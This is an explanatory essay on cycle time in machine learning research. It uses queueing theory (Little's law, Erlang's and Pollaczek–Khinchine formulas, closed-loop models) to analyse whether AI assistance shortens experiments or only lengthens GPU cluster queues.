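# Queue wait, run time and human analysis: where the time goes in machine learning research, and which part AI shortens

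## The steps from a hypothesis to a result, and where the time goes

Machine learning fits a model to examples instead of having a person write out the rules, as in ordinary programming. Most of what researchers know about doing it well comes from experiments. A researcher suspects that a change to the training data or the model's design will help, trains a model with the change, compares it with one without it, and decides whether to keep the change. Theory rarely settles such questions beforehand, so progress depends a good deal on how quickly researchers can complete experiments.

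AI systems now write much of the code for machine learning experiments, but people disagree about how much this speeds up research as a whole. Some think the supply of computing hardware limits the pace, so faster researchers would just wait longer for their turn to use it. Others expect output to rise anyway, and still others expect the limit to become the time people need to make sense of the results. The disagreement is largely about which part of the time between having a hypothesis and knowing whether it was right limits the pace.

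### Clusters, jobs and schedulers

Training a model takes an enormous number of similar multiplications, and GPUs (graphics processing units) are chips that do many of them at once. A small experiment might need eight GPUs for a day, and a large one might need thousands for weeks. GPUs are expensive, so everyone in a company or university usually shares a cluster, which is a group of machines in a data centre connected by a fast network.

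To run a program on a cluster, a researcher submits a short script that specifies the program, the number of GPUs it needs and its maximum run time. This request and the work that follows from it are called a job. A program called a scheduler (Slurm is a common one) collects the jobs from all users and starts each one when enough GPUs are free and the organisation's priority rules give it a turn. Until then the job waits in the queue. Once it starts, it normally has its GPUs to itself until it finishes or crashes, and then the scheduler assigns them to another job.

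### One experiment, 72 hours

Suppose a researcher thinks that removing duplicate documents from the training text will lower a small language model's error on unseen text. She already has a model trained on the original text to compare against. She needs to write a filter that removes the duplicates, run it, check that it hasn't removed anything valuable, and train one new model on what remains. The hours below are made-up round numbers for illustration.

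| Event | Clock | Hours since the start | What the interval before it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes down the hypothesis | Monday 10:00 | 0 | |
| She submits the job | Tuesday 00:00 | 14 | Preparation, 14 hours |
| The job starts | Wednesday 00:00 | 38 | Queue wait, 24 hours |
| The job finishes | Thursday 00:00 | 62 | Run time, 24 hours |
| She first opens the result | Thursday 08:00 | 70 | Nobody looking, 8 hours |
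| She records her decision | Thursday 10:00 | 72 | Analysis proper, 2 hours |

These six events divide the cycle time, which runs from the written hypothesis to the recorded decision, into three components. Queue wait is the time from submitting the job to its start, and run time is the time from its start to its finish. The rest is researcher time, the elapsed time when the next step depends on a person. Here that is the 14 hours before submission and the 10 hours after the job finishes. Each component happens to take 24 hours in this example, a third of the total.

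The choice of end points is partly a convention. Timing starts when the hypothesis is written down, because an idea can stay in someone's head for months without a date. It ends when someone makes a decision, even if the decision is to drop the idea, because a result that nobody has acted on has not yet changed what anybody does. Run time is all the time the job holds its GPUs, including any minutes spent loading data before training begins. The scheduler logs submission, start and finish automatically. The other three events are reliably recorded only if the researcher records them, which is one reason people know much more about cluster time than about their own.

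Analysis took only two of the last ten hours. For the other eight, the result sat on a disk while the researcher slept. On another day, it might have sat there while she was in meetings or busy with a different experiment. A team that knew only when the job finished and when the decision came would conclude that analysis took all ten hours.

Because of this hidden wait, saving time elsewhere can shorten the whole cycle by more or less than the time saved. Suppose an AI assistant takes four hours off the preparation, so that she submits at 20:00 on Monday, and the queue wait and run time stay the same. The job now finishes at 20:00 on Wednesday. If she still first looks at 08:00 on Thursday, the cycle still takes 72 hours, because the finished job waits four hours longer for her. If the assistant instead saves all 14 hours of preparation, the job finishes at 10:00 on Wednesday while she is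 at her desk, and she decides by noon. The cycle then takes 50 hours, a saving of 22. A team that times only the coding could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the effect on the whole cycle.

For the same reason, the timing of an AI system's analysis matters as well as its speed. A program that drafts a summary for her to read in the morning can save some of the two hours of analysis. One that opens the result at midnight and starts the right follow-up could also save the eight hours of waiting, if its judgement is good enough for researchers to let it act on its own.

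### Hands-on time

Researcher time includes hours when the researcher isn't working on the experiment. During the 14 hours of preparation, she also ate, answered messages and waited for the filter to process the data. Suppose she worked on the experiment for five hours before submitting the job, spent half an hour checking logs while it ran, and worked for two more hours at the end. Her hands-on time was then 7.5 hours, compared with 24 hours of researcher time and 72 hours of cycle time.

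Claims about AI assistance often concern hands-on time. "It writes the code in half the time" might well be true of the five hours, and would save her 2.5 hours. That is at most about 3.5% of the cycle time if she changes nothing else and the result does not happen to arrive at a better hour. But 2.5 hours is a third of the attention the experiment needed, and she can spend that time on something else. The saving therefore matters much more for how many experiments she can look after than for how soon this one ends.

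### Cycle time and throughput

Throughput is the number of experiments that a team, or a whole organisation, completes per day. Someone who does one 72-hour experiment after another completes a third of an experiment per day. If a group keeps ten such experiments going side by side, always starting a new one when an old one ends, it completes ten every three days, or 3.3 per day. Throughput has gone up tenfold and every single experiment takes exactly as long as before. Ten experiments are now started but undecided at any moment, which is the group's work in progress. (A simple identity, Little's law, ties these three quantities together; the next section sets it out.)

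Each of the ten lines of work is an experiment stream, with one job prepared, submitted and analysed at a time. For simplicity, this model divides the cluster into slots, each a block of GPUs that runs one job at a time. A stream occupies a slot for 24 hours out of every 72, so ten streams keep 3.3 slots busy on average and finish 3.3 jobs a day. At 7.5 hours of human attention per job, that takes about 25 hours a day, or a little over three people working eight-hour days.

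If AI assistance halves hands-on time from 7.5 hours to 3.75, the same three people can handle about twenty streams, so throughput could double even if cycle time stays the same. But twenty streams also need twice as many slots, and the queue wait may not stay at 24 hours. Much of the dispute about AI assistance is over whether the queue wait would grow with the extra demand.

If each experiment takes three days, ten independent experiments can run in parallel and finish in three days, but ten that each depend on the previous result take thirty. Researchers can partly get around this by running the next step before they know the result of the current one. For example, instead of waiting to learn which of four settings is best, they can run the next step for all four and discard three. This uses more GPUs, so it works best when GPUs are plentiful, and it fails when nobody can guess what the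 next question will be. A developer could therefore report a large rise in experiments per day without completing its longest sequences of dependent experiments any faster.

### When a run fails

Few experiments go through once and cleanly. A job crashes because it ran out of memory, or it finishes and the researcher discovers that the filter had also deleted half of the Wikipedia articles. Back it goes. The general way to count this is to ask how often an experiment visits each step and how long a visit takes, waiting included:

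cycle time = sum over steps of (visits to the step × (wait + work) per visit)

Take the same experiment, but let the job crash one hour after it starts. The researcher notices seven hours later, spends three hours finding and fixing the fault, and submits again. The second job waits 24 hours, like the first, and runs to the end. Holding the last step at ten hours gives:

| Step | Visits | Wait per visit | Work per visit | Total hours |
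|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Cluster | 2 | 24 | 12.5 (average of 1 and 24) | 73 |
| Debugging | 1 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Analysis | 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Whole experiment | | | | 107 |

One hour of failed computing has delayed the result by 35 hours, and most of that delay comes from waiting in the queue a second time. The crash wasted very little GPU time, so it would barely show up in a report on how the cluster spent its time.

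If each submission fails with probability *p*, independently of earlier ones, an experiment always needs a first submission, needs a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of submissions is therefore 1/(1 − *p*), which is 1.25 if one in five fails and 2 if one in two fails. Real failures are not independent, because fixing one bug may expose another that it was hiding, or may remove the last one. The formula still gives a rough estimate, and cluster records, discussed later, give some idea of how often jobs fail.

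I think the number of visits is the most neglected quantity here, and AI assistance could shorten or lengthen cycle time most by changing it.

A tool that catches the memory fault before she submits saves all 35 hours, while writing the code twice as fast saves 2.5. A tool that writes plausible code with a subtle fault can waste as much time. Researchers already protect themselves by trying a new program for a few minutes on a small machine that has no queue, which saves more time the longer the queue is.

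Researchers repeat some runs deliberately. Training involves chance, so they often train the same model from several random starting points to see whether a difference is larger than the noise. If a researcher submits five such runs together, they count as one visit to the cluster, which lasts until the slowest run finishes. If she submits one, looks at the result, and then decides she needs four more, she makes two visits and has to wait a second time.

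### Epoch AI's six phases

Others have divided research work differently, usually by task. The most detailed public attempt is *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each, and Epoch AI found its entries far too broad for AI research. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each task has a rating from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement).

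Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and sorted the work they described into six areas. Four of the areas formed a loop of creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

Taking the six names in their ordinary sense, they fit the three components roughly as follows.

| Phase | Where it falls in the cycle |
|---|---|
| Decide | Mostly before the hypothesis is on paper, so outside the cycle time; partly the decision at the end |
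| Design | Researcher time, before submission |
| Build | Researcher time, before submission, and again after a failure |
| Run | Run time, plus human attention during it |
| Analyse | Researcher time, after the job finishes |
| Communicate | Partly within researcher time, partly after the decision |

The left-hand column lists only tasks that people do, so it leaves out queue wait and the time a finished result sits unread. In the 72-hour example, the researcher's attention comes to 7.5 hours, so even a complete list of her tasks would cover only about a tenth of the elapsed time.

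Epoch AI's "Run" category covers three kinds of work: watching runs and rescuing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters healthy and busy, and keeping the systems that serve the public stable. Only the first belongs to a particular experiment. Repairing broken machines shortens everyone's queue but doesn't count toward any one experiment's hands-on time, and serving the public isn't part of an experiment. The 24 hours in which the GPUs do the training are not a human task, so an AI system could take over all the watching without shortening the run time, except when it rescued a run that would otherwise have failed.

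The list of tasks also doesn't show how many times researchers repeat each one. One of Owen's interviewees, for example, expected about five rounds of debugging for a complicated training method.

The taxonomy is meant to track which tasks AI can do, so none of this is a fault in it, but a share of tasks should not be read as a share of time. The writers call their ratings quite subjective and expect to revise the list, which appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI publishes as its authors' views, not necessarily its own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has adopted the 0 to 5 scale for a regular index of its own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used internal records such as Slack messages to put 26% of that work in August 2026 at level 4, up from under 1% in February. At level 4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level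 request and a person supervises.

That is a fast change in who does the work, by the company's estimate. The estimate doesn't include a cycle time, and readers can't calculate one without knowing which tasks make up the 26% and how long experiments wait between them. Even if Claude led every design and build task in the duplicate-text experiment, the answer would still come two days after the question if the queue stayed the same.

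## How queues behave: Little's law and the cost of a busy cluster

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to work out whether the queue would stay the same. The field goes back to Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who in 1909 published a model of the calls coming into the Copenhagen telephone exchange. Much of the theory needs only school algebra.

### Little's law

The simplest result ties together the three quantities from the last section:

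work in progress = throughput × cycle time

All three are averages over a long period. If a group has 30 experiments open on an average day and finishes 10 a day, each experiment must stay open for 3 days on average. The group can work this out from the two counts, without timing any experiments.

Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, proved Little's law, L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average number arriving per unit of time and W is the average time an item spends there. According to Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, Philip Morse had proved it for one type of queue in 1958 and challenged readers of his textbook to find a case where it failed. Operations managers use throughput instead of the arrival rate, which is equivalent as long as everything that enters the system also leaves it.

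To see why Little's law holds, suppose a team opens three experiments over six days and marks on a chart each day that an experiment is open.

| Experiment | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Days open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | × | × | | | | | 2 |
| B | | × | × | × | | | 3 |
| C | | | × | × | × | × | 4 |
| Number open | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Counting the marks row by row gives 9, which is 3 experiments times an average cycle time of 3 days. Counting column by column also gives 9, which is 6 days times an average of 1.5 open experiments. Dividing both totals by the 6 days shows that the average number of open experiments (1.5) equals the number finished per day (0.5) times the average cycle time (3 days).

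The derivation assumed nothing about the order in which the experiments finished, how long each one took or how many machines worked on them. This makes the law very general, but it can't predict much by itself because it only relates averages to one another. If AI assistance lets the group keep 60 experiments open instead of 30, the group could finish 20 a day in 3 days each or 10 a day in 6 days each, and the law would hold either way. Which happens depends on the cluster and the people.

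The chart started and ended with nothing open. A working group almost always has experiments open, so some will start before or finish after whatever period it measures. Over a long period, the parts that fall outside become small compared with the rest, and much of Little's proof goes into showing that their effect vanishes if the system is stationary, meaning that its behaviour doesn't drift over time. Little and Graves give practical conditions for operations that never empty: everything that enters must eventually leave, the amount of open work should be about the same at the start and end of the period, and the open work shouldn't be getting older on average.

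Their example of work getting older is a shop that stocks 100 dolls, sells two a week and replaces each one at once. By Little's law, a doll spends an average of 50 weeks on the shelf. But customers dislike dolls with mauve hats, and a tenth of the replacements have them. After five years, about half the dolls in stock have mauve hats, and those that sell spend only about 25 weeks on the shelf.

Research groups also abandon experiments without closing them, which distorts the estimate from Little's law. If a group finishes 10 experiments a day and has 30 open, the law gives an average of 3 days each. If the group has quietly given up on 10 of those 30, the 20 live ones take an average of 2 days. This is a good reason to record decisions to drop experiments as well as decisions to keep changes. A group with many old experiments can also tag a new batch and apply the law to that batch alone,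 since the law holds for any set of items that can be told apart from the rest.

The system in Little's law can be the whole path from hypothesis to decision, the cluster, or only the queue in front of the cluster, provided that all three averages refer to the same system. In the 72-hour example, each experiment spent 24 hours in the queue, 24 running and 24 with people. A group finishing 10 experiments a day therefore has on average 10 waiting, 10 running and 10 with people, which add up to the 30 in the example. The 10 running jobs occupy 10 slots, so a cluster with 12 slots would have a utilisation of 83%.

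When some jobs fail, Little's law gives a shorter time per job than per finished experiment. If one submission in five fails, 10 finished experiments a day require 12.5 jobs a day. With 25 jobs at the cluster, that is 2 days per job but 2.5 days per finished experiment. Submissions that the scheduler refuses should be either left out of the arrival count or counted with a time of zero.

### The cost of a busy slot

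Predicting how the wait changes with load requires assumptions about when jobs arrive and how long they run. The simplest model has a single slot that takes jobs in the order they are submitted. Jobs arrive at random, with a submission equally likely at any moment regardless of earlier ones. Utilisation, *u*, is the share of time the slot is busy. By Little's law applied to the slot alone, it equals the number of jobs arriving per hour times the average run time in hours.

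A new job has to wait for the running job to finish, if there is one, and then for every job already in the queue. It finds the slot busy with probability *u*. Let *r* be the average time that the running job still needs. By Little's law, the queue holds on average (jobs per hour × wait) jobs. Each needs one run time, so clearing them all takes *u* × wait. Adding the two parts gives

wait = *u* × *r* + *u* × wait

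which rearranges to

wait = *r* × *u*/(1 − *u*)

The usual textbook assumption about run times is that a running job is equally likely to finish in the next hour however long it has already been going (an exponential distribution). The time it still needs is then the same, on average, as the run time of a fresh job. So *r* is just the average run time, and the mean wait is run time × *u*/(1 − *u*). With runs that average 8 hours:

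| Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 32 hours |
| 90% | 72 hours |
| 95% | 152 hours |
| 99% | 792 hours |

Raising utilization from 80% to 95% gets 19% more work out of the slot but makes the wait nearly five times as long. Raising it further to 99% gets another 4% and adds almost four weeks to the wait.

Queue waits rise steeply as a cluster gets busier because idle hours can't be saved for later. If no job is ready at 04:00, that hour of the slot is lost, and if three people submit before lunch, only future idle hours can absorb the backlog. At 80% utilization, one hour in five is idle, so the slot needs 40 hours to work off one extra 8-hour job. At 95% it needs 160 hours, and everyone who submits in the meantime waits longer because of that job.

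Waits also vary widely around the average. Kingman (1962), in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic*, proved that under certain conditions the waits in a nearly full single-server queue follow an exponential distribution, with a mean that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *u*). At 95% utilisation and 8-hour runs, about one job in twenty waits more than 456 hours, three times the average, while nearly one in five starts within a day. Monthly average waits are therefore very noisy, which makes it hard to compare one month with the next.

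### Uneven run times and uneven submissions

Research jobs are often more uneven than the textbook assumes, since many are quick tests and a few go on for days. The usual measure of the unevenness is the squared coefficient of variation, *c*², which is the variance of the run times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every job takes equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution. The running job still needs *r* = run time × (1 + *c*²)/2 on average, so

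wait = run time × *u*/(1 − *u*) × (1 + *c*²)/2

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. Felix Pollaczek published it in 1930, and Aleksandr Khinchin recast it in the language of probability two years later.

If *c*² is 4, the average wait rises from 32 hours to 80 at 80% utilization and from 152 hours to 380 at 95%, even though the average job still takes 8 hours. A mix of nine jobs of 2 hours 40 minutes for every job of 56 hours has this *c*². The long jobs are a tenth of the total but take up 70% of the busy time, so a new job that finds the slot busy has usually arrived during a long one, which has 28 hours left on average. If every job took exactly 8 hours, the average waits would be 16 hours at 80% and 76 hours at 95%.

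Submissions can be uneven too. Kingman also gave his name to an approximation for this case:

wait ≈ run time × *u*/(1 − *u*) × (*c*² of the gaps between submissions + *c*² of the run times)/2

For random arrivals, *c*² is 1 and the approximation reduces to the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. If the gaps between arrivals are as uneven as the run times, with a *c*² of 4 each, the two waits become 128 and 608 hours. The approximation is most accurate close to full load, where waits are longest.

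An organisation can therefore shorten queue waits by making run times less variable, as well as by lowering utilisation. At 95% utilisation, cutting the *c*² of run times from 4 to 1 shortens the wait as much as lowering utilisation to about 88% would, and it doesn't reduce output.

### What sharing slots does

If ten teams each own one slot and keep it 80% busy, their jobs wait 32 hours on average, and often one team's job is waiting while another team's slot is idle. That can't happen if all ten teams put their jobs in one queue for whichever slot comes free. *Economies-of-scale in many-server queueing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) shows, for loads of 60%, 80% and 95%, that sharing a queue can substantially cut both the average delay and the chance of any delay.

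Erlang worked out the chance that a new job finds every slot busy. For *s* slots of which *a* = *s* × *u* are busy on average, it is

C = (*a*^*s*/*s*!) / [(1 − *u*) × (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*s*−1)/(*s*−1)!) + *a*^*s*/*s*!]

and the mean wait is

wait = run time × C / (*s* × (1 − *u*))

With one slot, C is simply *u*, and this is the formula from before. With ten slots, C is 0.41 at 80% utilisation and 0.83 at 95%. Runs that average 8 hours then wait as follows:

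| Slots behind one queue | Mean wait at 80% | Mean wait at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 hours | 152 hours |
| 10 | 1.6 hours | 13 hours |
| 100 | under a minute | 49 minutes |

Sharing reduces waiting in two ways. A job waits only when all the slots are busy, which happens less often with more slots. And when they are all busy, one comes free ten times as often with ten slots as with one.

*Multi-Server Queues* (2005), a set of teaching notes from the Technion in Israel, gives an airport example. Passengers arrive at 282 an hour, and each of five counters can handle 60 an hour, so the counters are busy 94% of the time. With a separate line at each counter, passengers wait 15.7 minutes on average. With one line for all five, they wait 2.85 minutes. The single line has about 13 people in it, nearly as many as each of the five separate lines, but it moves five times as fast. By Little's law,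 the average wait is the average queue length divided by the rate at which jobs leave the queue, so the length of a cluster's queue isn't enough to estimate the wait.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of sharing, because teams with separate GPUs lend them to each other, just as passengers in separate lines switch to a shorter one. Sharing can also add overhead, and it does not solve the problem of uneven runs. The same correction applies, at least roughly, so a *c*² of 4 raises the 1.6 and 13 hours to about 4 and 33.

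### Why large pools can run fuller

How much spare capacity does a cluster need? Imagine one with unlimited slots, so that every job starts at once. With random arrivals, the number of jobs running at any moment would vary around its average by roughly the square root of that average. If the average is 100, it typically varies by about 10 in either direction, and if the average is 10,000, by about 100. That is 10% of the average for the first cluster and 1% for the second. Spare capacity has to cover the variation, so it can grow much more slowly than the cluster does. This gives the square-root rule:

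slots = average demand + β × √(average demand)

The operator chooses β, and a larger β means shorter waits. The table below uses β = 1 and runs that average 8 hours.

| Average slots in demand | Slots provided | Utilisation | Jobs that wait at all | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 75% | 27% | 43 minutes |
| 100 | 110 | 91% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 99% | 22% | 1 minute |

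The share of jobs that wait barely changes while utilisation climbs to 99%. As van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain, Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt proved that this share settles between none and all only if spare capacity grows with the square root of demand. If spare capacity grows in proportion to demand, a large cluster has almost no waiting and many idle slots. If spare capacity stays fixed, nearly every job waits.

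Keeping a fixed number of spare slots as the load grows is an easy mistake to make. An exam question in the Technion notes describes a bank that hires one more clerk whenever the load grows by one clerk's worth of work, so it always has one to spare. With 2 clerks, they are busy 50% of the time, and with 51, they are busy 98% of the time. The average wait only rises from 0.04 to 0.097 of a working day, but the backlog rises from about 33 transactions to about 4,200. The bank that the question is based on did worse, with some departments falling two or three weeks behind, partly because its clerks couldn't share work as freely as the model assumes. A developer that buys exactly 20 slots when its researchers start submitting 20 slots' worth of extra work is following the bank's rule.

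A cluster needs more spare capacity when arrivals and service times vary more. *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems* gives rough approximations for how much this variation lowers the utilisation that an operator can aim for.

By these figures, a developer with thousands of slots could keep 99% of them busy while jobs waited a minute or so, but real clusters can behave very differently. On the cluster that *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored, the median wait was nearly 2 hours for single-GPU jobs and 2 days for jobs that needed several GPUs, although much of the hardware was underused. A later section covers such measurements. The model behind Erlang's formula leaves out at least four features of research that bear on them.

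### Bursts, large jobs and priorities

Researchers mostly submit jobs when they are awake. *DeepShare* (2026), which examined a week of records from a university cluster with 219 GPUs, found submissions concentrated between 10:00 and 12:00 and between 14:00 and 18:00, with far fewer at night. This pattern can lengthen waits. Suppose 24 jobs of exactly 8 hours arrive at a ten-slot cluster at 10:00 every morning. Ten start at once, ten at 18:00 and the last four at 02:00. Utilisation is 80% and the average wait is 6 hours, compared with 1.6 hours from Erlang's formula, even though nothing in the example is random. Kingman's approximation wouldn't capture this properly either, because it treats the gaps between submissions as independent of each other and of the time of day.

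The same cluster gave each of 12 groups a fixed monthly quota. A burst of submissions used up a group's quota, so its later jobs had to queue, and the GPUs then sat idle until the next busy period. Quotas are a way to share a cluster fairly, but they also split one large pool into 12 small ones, which loses much of the expected benefit of sharing.

Jobs that need many GPUs may have to wait even while some GPUs stand idle. This can't happen in Erlang's model, where each job needs one slot and no slot is free while jobs are waiting. *Stability for Two-class Multiserver-job Systems* (2020) explains that a job needing several servers may not fit into the free ones. If the scheduler keeps strictly to the order of submission, every job behind it waits too, including those small enough to fit. *Zero Queueing for Multi-Server Jobs* (2020) calls this head-of-queue blocking.

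Suppose that a cluster has ten slots, and that small jobs needing one slot alternate in the queue with large jobs needing all ten. Each job runs for 8 hours. The small job runs alone, because the large one behind it can't start until it finishes. Then the large job runs. In 16 hours the cluster does 88 slot-hours of work out of a possible 160, so its utilisation can't exceed 55%, however long the queue gets. At 50% utilisation, this cluster is already at about 91% of its real limit, and its queue will behave like that of a nearly full cluster. Idle GPUs alongside a long queue may mean that the cluster is badly run, but they don't prove it.

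Grosof and Ayhan (2025), in *Multiserver-job Response Time under Multilevel Scaling*, analysed a model in which every job needs either one server or all of them. They found that, at the same fraction of the maximum load a cluster can sustain, queues are much longer when the work is split evenly between small and very large jobs than when either kind dominates. They expect the same to hold for AI training. This is a problem for an organisation that runs thousands of small experiments and a few enormous training runs on the same machines.

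Their model starts jobs strictly in order, which most schedulers don't do. With backfilling, the scheduler lets a small job jump ahead into a gap that the blocked job can't use. Theorists know little about how much waiting this removes, but Green (1981), in *Comparing Operating Characteristics of Queues in Which Customers Require a Random Number*, had already shown that in many such systems some other order does better than first come, first served on measures such as the expected wait.

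Priorities also change the order in which jobs run. Suppose a fifth of the jobs on the single slot at 95%, where jobs waited 152 hours, had priority over the rest. If they have the same mix of run times as the others and don't interrupt a job that has already started, the standard formula for priority queues gives them a wait of about 9 hours and the others about 188. The average is still 152, so this kind of priority only moves the waiting from some people to others. Little's law holds within each priority class, as Little noted in 1961, so a team can check its own class without knowing anything about the rest.

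Putting short jobs first lowers the average wait, even though the slot does the same work. In the earlier uneven mix, with nine short jobs for every 56-hour one, the average wait was 380 hours at 95% utilisation. If short jobs go first, they wait about 27 hours and the long ones about 530, and the average falls to about 77. Whether this is a good trade depends on which results the organisation needs soonest, and those may well come from the long jobs.

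### Researchers who hold back

The fourth departure, which matters most for AI assistance, is that submissions can slow as the queue grows. Every formula so far assumes that they keep coming at the same average rate. At 95% utilisation the one-slot formula implies an average of 18 jobs waiting, which can happen only if people sometimes submit jobs with 18 or more ahead of them. A researcher who sees such a queue might instead run a smaller version of the experiment, drop the idea, or use a different machine. Often she has nothing to submit, because her next experiment depends on the result of a job still in the queue.

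People who test web servers make the same distinction. *LLMRunner* (2026), a tool for testing systems that serve language models, describes an open-loop test as one that sends requests at a set rate without waiting for replies. In a closed-loop test, a fixed number of simulated users each send a request, wait for the reply, pause to "think", and then send another. With *N* such users, the system can never hold more than *N* requests, as *How to Emulate Web Traffic Using Standard Load Testing Tools* (2016) points out, whereas an open queue has no upper limit.

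An experiment stream is a closed user because it submits its next job only after the last one finishes. If ten streams share one slot, a new job has at most nine jobs ahead of it, so with 8-hour runs the average wait can't exceed about 72 hours, even if the slot is always busy. The open formula gives 152 hours at 95% utilization and an infinite wait at 100%. The open formulas therefore overstate the wait on a cluster with closed users, most of all when the cluster is nearly full.

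There is some evidence of a gap in this direction. Kunkerkar (2026), in *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters*, applied Erlang's formula to Kueue, a program that queues jobs for clusters running the Kubernetes management software, and found that the formula consistently overestimated waits at moderate utilisation. It would also overestimate waits if run times were more regular than it assumes, so this isn't strong evidence that users were holding back.

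Waits can get shorter while slots are still scarce, because researchers respond to the shortage by submitting fewer experiments. The scheduler has no record of the experiments they didn't submit, so a developer that judged its need for GPUs by queue waits alone could wrongly conclude that it had enough. Software that submits jobs automatically would keep submitting them unless someone told it to stop, and enough of it would make a cluster behave more like the open model again.

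The open formulas also take the number of submissions per day as given, but AI assistance is likely to change it. A model of the dispute therefore has to start with a fixed number of streams, each waiting for its own results, and calculate how often they submit.

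## The view that compute sets the pace, so faster researchers only lengthen the queue

People who think that compute sets the pace argue that researchers can't tell whether an idea works without running experiments, which takes GPUs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, presents this argument through an imagined sceptic, then argues against it. The sceptic grants that AI systems could make better use of the GPUs, but only up to a point, after which extra researchers would add nothing.

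A small model makes the claim precise enough to calculate with.

### Streams and slots

Suppose *N* experiment streams share a cluster of *m* slots, and each experiment needs researcher time *Z* and run time *S*.

A stream that never queues still needs *Z* + *S* for each experiment, so *N* streams together finish at most *N*/(*Z* + *S*) experiments per unit of time. A slot finishes at most one job every *S*, so *m* slots finish at most *m*/*S*. Throughput can't exceed either limit:

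throughput ≤ the smaller of *N*/(*Z* + *S*) and *m*/*S*

Each stream always has exactly one experiment open, so work in progress is *N*, and Little's law gives

cycle time = *N* / throughput

The queue wait is the cycle time minus *Z* and *S*. The slots limit output, and once output reaches that limit, each extra stream only lengthens the cycle.

This model comes from the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, where the people at the terminals were closed users in the sense of the last section. Denning and Buzen, in *The Operational Analysis of Queueing Network Models* (1978), derived the interactive response time formula for such a system:

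*R* = *M*/*X* − *Z*

*M* is the number of terminals, *X* the number of commands completed per second, *Z* the time a person thinks between commands, and *R* the time the computer takes to answer. Jain (2010) calls the formula the interactive response time law in his lecture slides. For experiment streams, *R* is the queue wait plus the run time.

In one of their examples, 30 people each think for 20 seconds between commands, and each command needs one second of processor time. The processor can complete at most one command per second, so an answer takes at least 30 − 20 = 10 seconds. If they thought for only 10 seconds, an answer would take at least 20 seconds.

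Models of this kind have done well in tests. Denning and Buzen report that one predicted response times on the University of Michigan's time-sharing system to within 10%. The models fit a research group less closely, because researchers may hold back jobs when the queue is long.

### Thirty streams on ten slots

Suppose a cluster has 10 slots, jobs run for 24 hours, and 30 streams each need 24 hours of researcher time per experiment. Without queueing, each stream would finish an experiment every 48 hours, so together they would finish 15 a day. The slots can finish only 10 a day, so the cycle time is 30/10 = 3 days, or 72 hours, of which 24 are queue wait, as in the experiment from the beginning.

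If AI assistance halves researcher time to 12 hours, the streams could finish 20 experiments a day if none had to queue, but the slots still finish 10. The cycle time is still 72 hours, and the queue wait grows to 36. If the researchers use agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) to run 60 streams instead of 30, output remains 10 a day and each experiment takes 6 days.

| | Streams | Researcher time | Output per day | Cycle time | Queue wait |
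|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 24 hours | 10 | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Researcher time halved | 30 | 12 hours | 10 | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Streams doubled as well | 60 | 12 hours | 10 | 144 hours | 108 hours |

As the assistance moves experiments from people to the queue, the queue grows from 10 experiments to 15 and then to 45, while the number people are handling falls from 10 to 5.

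Someone who holds this view can accept that AI assistance saves the organisation labour and still deny that it speeds up research. At 7.5 hours of attention per experiment, 10 experiments a day need 75 hours of human work, which is more than nine people's time. If the assistant halves this, the same 10 experiments need less than five people's time.

A team can also gain at the expense of its neighbours. Suppose only 10 of the 30 streams get the assistant, and all 30 share one queue. The queue wait settles at about 28.5 hours. The assisted streams finish an experiment every 64.5 hours instead of every 72, while the other 20 slow to one every 76.5 hours. Total output is still 10 experiments a day. A pilot study comparing the two groups would find a clear benefit from AI assistance, but that result would not hold if every stream had the assistant.

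Denning and Buzen give an example of the same effect, in which one machine runs long background jobs and also serves people at terminals, who mostly need the disk. With a processor five times as fast, the machine gets through many more background jobs, which then crowd the disk. The wait for an answer at the terminals rises from 4 seconds to at least 7.8.

### How many streams it takes

With 10 streams on the same 10 slots, however, each stream always finds a free slot, so output is 10 experiments every 48 hours, or 5 a day. Halving researcher time cuts the cycle from 48 to 36 hours and raises output to 6.7 a day.

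The two limits on throughput are equal when

*N* = *m* × (*Z* + *S*)/*S*

With 24 hours of researcher time this crossover is at 20 streams, and with 12 hours it is at 15. Halving researcher time therefore does the following:

| Streams | Output per day | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 → 6.7 | 48 → 36 hours |
| 15 | 7.5 → 10 | 48 → 36 hours |
| 18 | 9 → 10 | 48 → 43 hours |
| 20 | 10 → 10 | 48 → 48 hours |
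| 30 | 10 → 10 | 72 → 72 hours |

With up to 15 streams, the cycle shortens by the full 12 hours saved. With 18, the cluster fills up partway through the improvement, and the cycle shortens by about 5 hours. With 20 or more, the time saved is spent waiting in the queue, so the cycle gets no shorter. AI assistance also lowers the number of streams needed to fill the cluster, so a group that gained a lot from its first assistant may gain nothing from a better one, even with the same cluster and number of streams.

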